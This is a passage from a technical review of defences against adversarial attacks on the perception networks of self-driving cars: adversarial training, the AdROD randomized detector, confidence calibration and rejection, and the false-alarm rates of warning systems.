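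Each of the seven attack steps in training needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes about eight times as long as usual, including the weight update. The network also has to be larger, which is a concern for cars with limited computing power on board. Very small networks trained against this attack ended up giving every image the same label. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, but the network still classified 45.8 per cent of test images correctly under a 20-step attack.

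Training can fail to protect the network if the inner search is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with attacks that take a single large step, it learned to handle those but had no resistance to multi-step attacks with the same budget. The objective also gives no guarantee for changes outside $S$, and a black and white sticker far exceeds a budget of 8 brightness levels.

### From faint noise to patches

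Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training on faint noise protects against the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They pasted the stickers digitally onto 40 stop signs from the LISA dataset. Most of the trained classifiers did barely better than the undefended one. The best, trained with a limit on the noise that was raised in stages, classified fewer than half the signs correctly under the stronger attacks.

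The reason might be that training on noise is too hard, or that noise is the wrong thing to train on. The same networks resisted faint noise much better than stickers, which suggests the second explanation.

Their remedy was to train on a crude model of a sticker, a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pattern. Searching every position and pattern together would take far too long, so they split the task. First they slide a plain grey rectangle across the image to find where it raises the loss most. Then they run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries only those.

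The classifier retrained with squares of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5 per cent of the image, got over 90 per cent of the stickered stop signs right, or about 85 per cent with the faster search. It recognised every clean stop sign, and its accuracy over all 16 sign classes was about 95 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent before retraining. The stickers were not squares and the classifier had never trained on them, so some protection carried over to a new attack. But both attacks change a small area strongly. The shape of the rectangle also mattered, since training with rectangles of 10 by 5 pixels worked noticeably less well.

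Detectors are harder to train this way because one image may contain many objects, and each could carry a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *PBCAT* that the rectangle method would need $t + k$ passes through the network for each object, where $t$ is the number of positions tried and $k$ is the number of steps to fill the rectangle. With 10 positions, 30 steps and seven objects, a single weight update would take 280 passes.

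Training against universal patches, which work on many images at once, takes additional computation because the best patch depends on the network's weights. These change with every update, so a patch computed earlier in training soon goes out of date. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) keep a large set of patches and adapt them slightly as the network learns. This made a traffic-light detector considerably more robust to universal patches with little extra computation.

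### Patches alone are not enough

Li and colleagues need only one pass per update because they use the same gradient computation for the weights and the attack. Each object in a training image has a 50 per cent chance of getting a patch. To place the patch, the algorithm picks a random square inside the object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change does the most damage. It also adds faint noise of up to 4 brightness levels to the whole image.

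The detector was tested on people, with an ordinary patch and with two kinds of patterned clothing that hide the wearer from detectors. The clothing covers most of the body and did not appear in training. The attacker had full knowledge of each defended network. The table gives average precision in per cent for Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them.

| Training | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
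|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT (selected parts of patches and faint noise) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not protect against the clothing. It did not protect against patches either, perhaps because the quickly made training patches were weaker than the carefully optimised test patch. Training on faint noise, which no attacker can print, protected much better against these attacks, and training on both worked best. The full method lowered average precision by less than one point on clean photographs from the set used for the patch test.

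This fits badly with the 2019 results for sign classifiers, where noise training was nearly useless. A likely explanation is that Li and colleagues built their detector from a network that others had already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. A different noise-training method that didn't start from such a network scored only 1.4 per cent on the repeating texture. They left out the YOLO family because no such pre-trained network exists for it.

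The gains also varied between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the full method reached only 16.8 per cent on the repeating texture. In videos, the trained Faster R-CNN detected people wearing the printed clothing in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no counts.

### Tests on driving tasks

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained two neural networks on one kind of attack and tested them on the others. YOLOv8 detected stop signs, and the network from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, estimated the distance to the car ahead. The attacks were random noise, a one-step gradient attack, a multi-step gradient attack called Auto-PGD, and patches, for which they used RP2 on the signs and a similar method on the car ahead.

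Training on RP2 made the stop-sign detector worse against other attacks. Its average precision was 40.8 per cent under the one-step attack, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector, and 55.1 under random noise, compared with 70.5. Training on the gradient attacks raised the score under random noise to between 94 and 99 per cent. But on signs with RP2 patches, the undefended detector scored 89.0 per cent, while the retrained networks scored between 82.0 and 87.8. The lowest score came from the network trained on a mixture of all four attacks, including RP2. That network found slightly more of the patched signs than the undefended detector, 89 per cent compared with 84, but made more false detections.

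Training on the mixture helped a good deal with estimating the distance to the car ahead. Under Auto-PGD, the undefended network overestimated the distance by 34.5 metres on average when the other car was within 20 metres. Mixed training cut that error to 5.8 metres, which could still make a car brake too late. At 60 to 80 metres, the network with mixed training underestimated the distance by 43 metres under random noise, while the undefended network was off by 14 centimetres. Chen and colleagues treat this as a trade-off for protection at close range. But under the three other attacks, the error of the network with mixed training at that distance was at most 1.5 metres, so the 43-metre figure could also be a misprint or the result of a fault in one test.

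All these results probably make the defence look more effective than it is. Training on random noise cut the error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 7.4 metres, whereas PRBench found that such training gives almost no protection against strong attacks. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues prepared the attacked images once, on the original network, and did not attack each retrained network. Auto-PGD also did far less damage than random noise to the stop-sign detector, which stayed at 95.1 per cent, so the attack was clearly not working properly there.

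Two studies of lane keeping report more encouraging results. *Securing the Lane* (2025), from Graz University of Technology, compared defences against patches on the road for four lane-detection networks in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Adversarial training and added Gaussian noise both made attacks significantly less successful without loss of accuracy, while blurring the image helped little. However, an attacker can prepare for added noise by optimising the patch to work on average across many random samples of it.

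*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested a simulated car in which one network finds the lane and a second uses the image and the lane to choose a steering angle. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger changes. Adversarial training of the steering network alone consistently improved the car's safety. Because the attacks altered the digital image directly, the result helps identify which network to train but provides little evidence about protection against physical attacks such as stickers.

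### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

AdROD, which Wu, Guo and colleagues designed for hiding attacks, instead generates up to ten random variants of the detector for each frame and combines their detections. An attacker optimises a patch for particular weights, and a detector with different weights may not react to it in the same way.

The variants come from a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a list of random numbers $z$ as input, and each new list produces a new detector. Generating every weight of a small YOLO detector would take a hypernetwork of 635 million parameters, 88 times the size of the detector. AdROD keeps the original weights $\Theta$ of each layer and generates only a correction:

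$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If $\Theta$ has $b$ rows and $a$ columns, then $B$ has $b$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $a$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, here 4, so for a layer with 256 rows and 256 columns, the hypernetwork outputs 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This shrinks the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Accuracy was best at a rank of 32, but robustness fell as the rank rose.

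During training, the hypernetwork produces $K = 3$ detectors at a time and minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_n^2$$

The first term is the average detection loss on clean photographs. The second penalises variants that are too alike, using $\gamma_n$, the average absolute correlation between the weights of two variants in layer $n$. Training takes about ten hours on one graphics card.

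Different weights alone were not enough, so each variant also gets its own version of the image. AdROD divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels inside each block. To set the order, it takes the random numbers $z$ that also determine the weights and averages them in groups to get 16 values. The ranking of these values gives the order for the red channel, and green and blue use the same order shifted by one place in either direction. Each variant learns to process images shuffled in its own way, and the fine pattern of a patch is scrambled differently for each one.

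The two measures work far better together. In a test with SysAdv patches on stop signs, ten near-identical variants missed the sign in 70.5 per cent of frames. Different weights reduced this to 61.3 per cent, shuffling to 49.8 per cent, and both together to 19.5 per cent. Shuffling the image gave worse results with an ordinary detector, which hasn't been trained on shuffled images.

In principle, a pattern made of large, even areas can pass through the shuffle almost intact, because the shuffle leaves the average colour of each block unchanged. There is limited evidence of this in the results. AdROD cut the success rate of ordinary SysAdv patches by 73 per cent, but that of a smooth version by only 59 per cent.

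### Disagreement as a warning

Accepting every object that any of the ten variants detects adds many false detections, and it lowered mean average precision on clean photographs from 56.2 to 42.4 per cent. The continuous mode, AdROD-I, uses disagreement between the variants to separate real objects from false detections. A patch that hides a stop sign from only some variants makes their scores for that spot vary widely, whereas an ordinary false detection tends to get a similar low score from all of them.

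AdROD-I therefore keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps less confident boxes only at the ten spots in the frame where the scores vary most. It then adds what the original detector finds in the unshuffled image. This brought mean average precision back up to 54.1 per cent.

AdROD-I is much slower than the plain detector. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, it handles only 5.4 frames a second, compared with 66.9 for the plain detector. At 40 km/h, a car using AdROD-I would travel 2.1 metres between frames.

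AdROD-II, the on-demand mode, runs only the original detector until an object vanishes. A tracker predicts each object's position and apparent size in the next frame. Objects that drive away shrink before they disappear, but an object hidden by a patch often vanishes from one frame to the next. If an object vanishes this suddenly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates variants one at a time until one detects it again. It runs at 68.7 frames a second in normal driving, about as fast as the original detector alone, and averages 13.9 under attack.

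The trigger requires the car to have detected the object at least once, so a patch that works continuously from the moment the sign comes into view never sets it off. Wu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the variants at regular intervals as well.

### How AdROD compares with training on attacks

The main comparison covers ten attacks on four kinds of object, with patches pasted digitally onto photographs. An attack succeeds on a frame if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong label or places its box badly. One rival defence is a detector adversarially trained on stop signs with patches. The others process the image. One applies JPEG compression, LGS smooths busy areas, SAC and Jedi look for the patch and remove it, and ObjectSeeker covers parts of the image in turn. The table gives the percentage of frames on which attacks succeeded.

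| Object | Attack | Undefended | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Trained on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1 | 80.8 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
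| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light | Flush patch | 44.3 | 42.4 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| Traffic light | Wide patch | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car | Fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
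| Car | Free position | 86.8 | 88.1 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 28.8 |

The trained detector beats AdROD in every stop-sign row, though only slightly in most. It removes between a third and a half of the successful attacks on traffic lights and cars. It gives no protection for people, and does worse than no defence against the square patch. AdROD, which was not trained on any of the attacks, ranks first or second in all ten rows.

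It also did best against see-through patterns covering the whole stop sign, up to an opacity of 30 per cent. Above that, every detector performed poorly.

The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training. The adversarially trained detector was trained on one class of object with one type of attack, which is close to the worst case for transfer. Li and colleagues trained on 80 classes with patches and faint noise, and their detector coped with clothing that was not in its training data. Wu, Guo and colleagues do not test AdROD against that method, though they could have, since AdROD also works with Faster R-CNN. There it cut the success rate of an outdoor attack from 63.5 per cent of frames to about 9 per cent. We don't yet know whether AdROD or Li and colleagues' method transfers better to new attacks.

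The attacker in the table is also uninformed, since every patch was the product of a search on the undefended detector.

### On the road and in simulation

For an outdoor test, Wu, Guo and colleagues printed a SysAdv patch, fixed it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It then hid the sign in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all of them between 8 and 4, and in 46 per cent over the last few metres. Against the defended detectors, it succeeded in an average of 2.5 per cent of frames over the approach for AdROD-I and 5.8 per cent for AdROD-II. The detector trained on stop signs resisted the patch about as well, while one trained on people with patches did much worse.

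That approach suited AdROD-II, which had 8 metres to see the sign before it vanished. The attack was also weak in driving terms. A car travelling at up to 27 km/h can stop within 12 metres, so one that had seen and remembered the sign would have been safe without any defence.

A vehicle security challenge run by a third party was harder. The car drove at 20 km/h and recorded ten frames a second with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. A patch optimised for high resolution succeeded in 75.9 per cent of frames against the undefended detector, 31.0 per cent against AdROD-I and 34.5 per cent against AdROD-II. For a patch optimised for low resolution, the figures were 71.9, 21.9 and 34.4 per cent. The AdROD-I rates are about nine to twelve times its rate in the outdoor test, and the AdROD-II rates are about six times its rate there. The percentages match whole numbers of frames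 out of 29 for the first patch and 32 for the second, so the samples were probably tiny. The safest reading is that AdROD more than halved the success rate under conditions its designers did not choose.

A car can still stop at a sign when its detector has a miss rate of a third. Wu, Guo and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, using a car that starts braking once the detector has found the stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at all speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car's performance worsened rapidly as its speed rose. Both modes of AdROD stopped the car every time up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still stopped it every time, but AdROD-II failed on rare occasions because the car detected the sign in too few frames to start tracking it.

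Those runs assumed 20 frames a second, nearly four times the rate AdROD-I reaches on the small computer, so the team repeated them at lower rates. At 5 frames a second and 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops, while AdROD-II missed more at 5 to 10 frames a second. The slower mode was safer at the highest speed tested, as long as the computer has no other work to do. The team did not test speeds above 40 km/h, though many roads with stop signs carry faster traffic.

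AdROD does not address appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that aren't there, and it may even make them easier. AdROD-I accepts a confident detection from any one of its ten variants, so a false sign only has to fool one of them in a given frame. Wu, Guo and colleagues say that further checks would be necessary against these attacks, but they do not measure whether AdROD makes them easier.

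### Did the informed attackers try hard enough?

Randomness protects only if the attacker cannot plan for it. An attacker has to print a patch before the car arrives, so they cannot tailor it to the random numbers used in a particular frame. But with a copy of AdROD, they can generate as many variants as they like and look for a patch that fools most of them, which is the same method as averaging over distances and lighting.

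Wu, Guo and colleagues simulated such attackers. All of them know the original detector, and some also have a set of weights that AdROD generated earlier, the hypernetwork itself, or both. Each looks for a patch that hides the stop sign from the original detector and from two or ten variants. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the resulting patches succeeded.

| Attacker also has | Variants in the search | Success against undefended detector | Success against AdROD-I |
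|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Earlier weights | 2 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| Hypernetwork | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| Both | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Earlier weights | 10 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| Hypernetwork | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Both | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

Knowledge helped the attacker a little when there were two variants, but with ten, the informed attackers did no better than the uninformed one and possibly worse. When the attacker also tried to make the variants agree, to avoid triggering the disagreement rule, the success rate fell again. Wu, Guo and colleagues conclude that AdROD makes the attack too hard because a single patch has to fool too many different detectors at once.

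Another explanation is that the search was too weak. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's patch, so extra knowledge cannot reduce what they can achieve. The gaps between 19.5 per cent and the ten-variant results could be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points with about 256 test images. The drop from 25.7 to 15.3 per cent is harder to explain by chance. Ten variants represent AdROD's random detectors better than two do, so a search that runs to the end should find a better patch with ten.

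Attackers who know the target model normally do more damage. Li and colleagues trained three detectors, and patches optimised on each one harmed it more than patches optimised on the other two. FCOS, a single-stage detector, had an average precision of 58 per cent under patches optimised on it and about 80 per cent under the others.

The column for the undefended detector may help explain why the ten-variant patches failed. AdROD-I adds the original detector's findings to its own, so a patch normally has to fool that detector too. The uninformed attacker's patch fooled the original detector in 72.8 per cent of frames, and AdROD-I still detected the sign in nearly three quarters of these. The ten-variant patches fooled the original detector far less often, but when they did, AdROD-I detected the sign in only about 30 to 45 per cent of frames. These patches may therefore have been much better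 at fooling the variants and have failed mainly because they became less effective against the original detector. Alternatively, the frames still affected may show small or blurred signs that any patch would hide.

A few more experiments would show whether AdROD resists attack or was only tested with a weak search. One would start the search from the uninformed patch, give the original detector more weight, and add steps and fresh starts until the success rate stops rising. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on single images to show that the results clustered. On handwritten digits, more steps and restarts lowered their defended network's accuracy from 93.2 to 89.3 per cent. Another experiment would use a plain grey patch of the same size to measure how many signs AdROD misses just because something covers them. If a thorough search still succeeded in only about a quarter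 of frames, AdROD's resistance would be real. If success rose towards the 60 or 70 per cent seen on the undefended detector, the random variants would protect only against attackers who stop searching early.

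## Can low confidence reveal that the network is being fooled?

A defence can try to make the network less confident when it is wrong, so that the car ignores the answer or drives more cautiously. An ordinary network's confidence is useless for this because attacks usually raise it. Training can make confidence a more reliable warning, but attackers who aim for high confidence as well as a wrong label still evade it much of the time. A warning also helps only if the car has a safe way to respond.

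### Why attacked images get high confidence

An attack usually keeps raising the wrong label's raw score after the label changes, until its budget is used up. The network's confidence in that label rises with the score.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how well low confidence reveals an attack on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used AUROC, here the chance that a random clean image gets higher confidence than a random attacked one. A perfect warning signal would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Confidence scored 0.37 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, 0.105 at 4 levels and 0.023 at 8. At 8 levels, the attacked image therefore had the higher confidence in about 98 per cent of pairs. An alarm for unusually high confidence would catch these attacks,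 but an attacker could avoid it by stopping once the network gave the wrong label with normal confidence.

Calibration on ordinary data does not solve the problem. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its chance of being right, so that nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

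$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ using ordinary images. The scaling hardly changes the ranking of images by confidence.

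In the stop-sign example at the start, the network's confidence was 0.991 for the clean sign and 0.993 for the false speed limit. With $T = 2$, these fall to 0.883 and 0.921, so any threshold that rejects the false answer still rejects the true one.

Attackers can also target calibration itself. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) changed the confidence of a German traffic sign classifier, which was 97.2 per cent accurate, without changing its predicted labels. An attack that only queried the network, typically about 100 times per image, cut the average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59 and raised the calibration error from 0.019 to 0.396. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) also found that attacks can badly damage calibration, and they derived limits on the damage possible within a given attack budget.

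### Training the network to be unsure

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked images correctly and with high confidence right up to the edge of the budget, and errors often appear just beyond it. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduced a method, CCAT, that instead teaches the network to become less confident as the change to the image grows, in the hope that its confidence will stay low beyond the budget.

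For half of each training batch, the algorithm searches for the change $\delta$ that gives some wrong label the highest confidence. It then sets the target probabilities to

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ gives all the probability to the true label and $1/K$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ classes. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the transition steep. With ten classes, a change of one tenth of the budget already lowers the target for the true label to 0.41. At half the budget the target is almost uniform. The other half of the batch consists of clean images with their normal labels.

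The system rejects any answer whose confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. The team set $\tau$ on separate clean images so that the system rejected at most 1 per cent of those the network classified correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, $\tau$ was about 0.6.

Because rejected answers are no longer errors, the usual error rate under attack needs a new definition. With $c$ as the confidence, robust error with rejection is

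$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\big]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\big]}$$

The fraction is the number of images for which a wrong answer passes the threshold, divided by the number for which at least one allowed version passes it.

Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, most designed to maximise confidence in a wrong label, and kept the worst result for each image. The table shows robust error with rejection, as a percentage. The networks given standard adversarial training, which here also used half clean images, had a rejection threshold too.

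| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Small change to every pixel value, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| The same with twice the budget | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on overall size of the change ($p=2$) | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| A few pixels changed by any amount | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
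| Border 3 pixels wide changed by any amount | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT did much better against most attacks not used in its training, and lost less accuracy on clean images. The border is the attack most like a sticker, though it covers about a third of the image. CCAT worked very well against the border on house numbers but failed on two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images.

The results also depended on how many attack runs were combined. On house numbers, CCAT's error was 23.6 per cent under the most effective single run, but rose to 39.1 per cent when 84 runs were combined. For standard adversarial training, combining runs raised the error only from 52.1 to 56.0 per cent.

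### What stronger attacks did to these results

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked CCAT again with better searches. They set thresholds that rejected 5 per cent of correctly classified clean images, and counted a failure if the network misclassified or rejected the clean image, or accepted a wrong answer under attack. On CIFAR-10, CCAT failed on 72.3 per cent of images, while standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on 50.0 per cent. With twice the budget, the figures were 91.2 and 89.5 per cent. CCAT also did slightly worse on house numbers, though it kept a large advantage on handwritten digits at the larger budget.

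This overturns much of the 2020 result for larger changes of the same kind. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues did not repeat the tests with borders or a few strongly changed pixels, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the better figures for those attacks.

They also found that CCAT rejects images too easily. If rejecting a barely altered image counts as a failure, changes of at most 0.4 of a brightness level were enough to make CCAT fail on every image in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A camera that records whole levels would round such changes away, but the result shows how small a change can make CCAT reject an image it would otherwise accept.

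One method rejects an answer if a short search finds a nearly identical image with a different label. It cut the losses on CIFAR-10 to 42.9 per cent, or to 78.1 per cent at twice the budget. The search takes ten gradient steps for every image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) suggests that the problem persists. The benchmark compared adversarially trained networks by how many attacked images they could answer while keeping errors to 5 per cent of the accepted answers. Three recent methods classified 50 to 55 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but could answer only 18 to 26 per cent within that limit because their uncertainty estimates did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

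The team's alternative, Evidential Adversarial Training, has the network output an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$ for each class. The probabilities are

$$p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)}$$

With no evidence, all ten classes get a probability of 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest, that class gets 0.91. Training penalises any change in the logarithm of $e_c + 1$, where $e_c$ is the evidence for class $c$, when someone attacks the image, so that an attack cannot add much evidence or move it to another class.

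Average accuracy over clean and attacked images rose from 70.3 per cent with the best earlier method to 71.8 per cent. A measure of accepted errors across all thresholds fell from 7.68 to 6.52. These results support Stutz's idea that training should target confidence directly, but the gain is modest. The test attacks were designed to produce wrong labels, not specifically to pass the rejection threshold, and stronger attacks weakened CCAT by passing that threshold.

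### Other warning signals

Another approach tests whether the network's answer is stable under small changes to the image, rather than how confident the network is. Kalita and Singh rotated, brightened and blurred each image slightly, changed its contrast, added noise and compressed it. They combined the share of versions that kept the label with the change in confidence. This score separated clean from attacked images far better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at the three attack budgets. However, it was worse than confidence at finding ordinary errors on clean data, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

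Kalita and Singh then let the attacker penalise unstable answers. At a budget of 4 levels, a strong penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6 per cent of labels, compared with 98 per cent without the penalty. They conclude that an attacker can rarely both fool the network and keep its answer stable. But with a weaker penalty, the attack still changed 70 per cent of labels and lowered the AUROC to 0.67, so many of its wrong answers would probably pass as normal.

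Disagreement between several networks can also warn of an attack, as it does among the random variants in Wu and colleagues' AdROD. But an attack designed for one network often works on others. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of two different classifiers and attacked only one, the pair's average confidence on everyday objects and animals still fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025), the outputs of a network trained only on normal LiDAR data became much more uncertain when the data contained false points. However, the false points were scattered evenly, not arranged to keep the uncertainty low.

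Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise inputs unlike the training data. They could help against appearing attacks, because a poster that the network reads as a stop sign is not a stop sign. But an attacker can also make the poster look familiar to the detector. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked images from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes in this way. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, they reduced the AUROC of plain softmax confidence to 0.04.

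The defence computes the score on 25 noisy copies of the image, takes the median and gives extra credit to high scores that vary little between copies. This raised the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The best version reached 0.59, or 0.81 when the attack budget was 2 levels. The attacker in these tests targeted the original score, not the smoothed one, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do more damage.

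Ordinary adversarial training does not fix these detectors either. *HALO* (2025) uses a small two-dimensional example to argue that the network must also train on attacked inputs that belong to none of its classes.

### What the car does after rejecting an answer

Researchers who study rejection often count discarding a wrong answer as a success, but a car that discards one still has to act. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a "speed limit 60" sign and then may not know what speed to choose and may need a person to step in.

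Slowing down gives the car more time but can surprise the driver behind. A map can show permanent stop signs and speed limits but may lack temporary signs at roadworks. Handing over to the driver takes time that the car may not have. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a car at 40 km/h travels 56 metres, more than the 50 metres at which the stop sign in the earlier example became legible.

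Rejecting weak detections does not help against hiding attacks, because the attacker wants the car to discard them. The car would instead have to treat a weak detection as a possible stop sign and slow down, which would cause more false alarms.

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested an end-to-end defence for lane keeping. The attack used a patch on the road, made to look like dirt, to steer a car running OpenPilot out of its lane. The network's confidence in the lane lines dropped as the car approached the patch, and the defence used this drop to detect the attack.

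When confidence falls below a threshold, the system reuses the most confident output from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds. It also estimates how uncertain the position of each lane line is:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{data}}$$

The model term is the variance over 20 runs with dropout, and the data term is the variance that the network predicts from the image. The planner shifts the lane lines by $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ to get a cautious estimate of the safe area, and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. The controller steers within that area while the car brakes towards a minimum speed.

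In a driving simulator at 72 km/h, the patch pushed the original system 0.8 to 1.2 metres off course, enough to leave the lane. With the defence, the deviation was 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55 to 91 per cent depending on the patch. The stored frames can account for only part of this reduction, because the patch in one example was 96 metres long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at that speed. Most of the protection must therefore come from cautious steering and braking.

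Lane keeping also suits this defence unusually well, because the lane seldom changes much in a third of a second. If the network has never read a stop sign correctly, it has no useful earlier reading to reuse. The patch came from an earlier attack on OpenPilot and was not designed to keep the network's confidence high. A patch that kept it high would not have triggered the alarm. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often their system would brake unnecessarily on ordinary roads.

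### How many false alarms can a driver accept?

A threshold that rejects 1 per cent of good answers would cause frequent false alarms in a car. A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so with one decision per frame, the car would get 720 false alarms an hour, or one every 5 seconds. If it made such decisions only when a sign was in view, say 5 per cent of the time, there would still be 36 an hour. The threshold used by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, which rejects 5 per cent of good answers, would give five times as many.

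Requiring several alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if errors in successive frames are independent. Three false alarms in a row would then have a probability of one in a million, so the car would react to a false alarm about once every 14 hours. It would react only two frames later than with a single alarm, a delay of 0.1 seconds, or 1.1 metres at 40 km/h.

But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a faded sign that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. Suppose that 1 per cent of frames still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 720 alarms then form 144 separate episodes an hour, and 92 of them last at least three frames. To get below one false alarm an hour, the car must wait for 24 alarms in a row. That adds 1.15 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 13 metres,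 nearly half of the 28.6 metres within which the car in the earlier example could still correct a misread stop sign.

The wait is longer still if the alarm misses some attacked frames. If it has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, three alarms in a row take 14 frames on average, or 0.7 seconds. A rule that accepts three alarms within five frames would react sooner but let through more false alarms. Comparing the sign's position across frames or checking it with another sensor can add information that repeated alarms from the same network lack.

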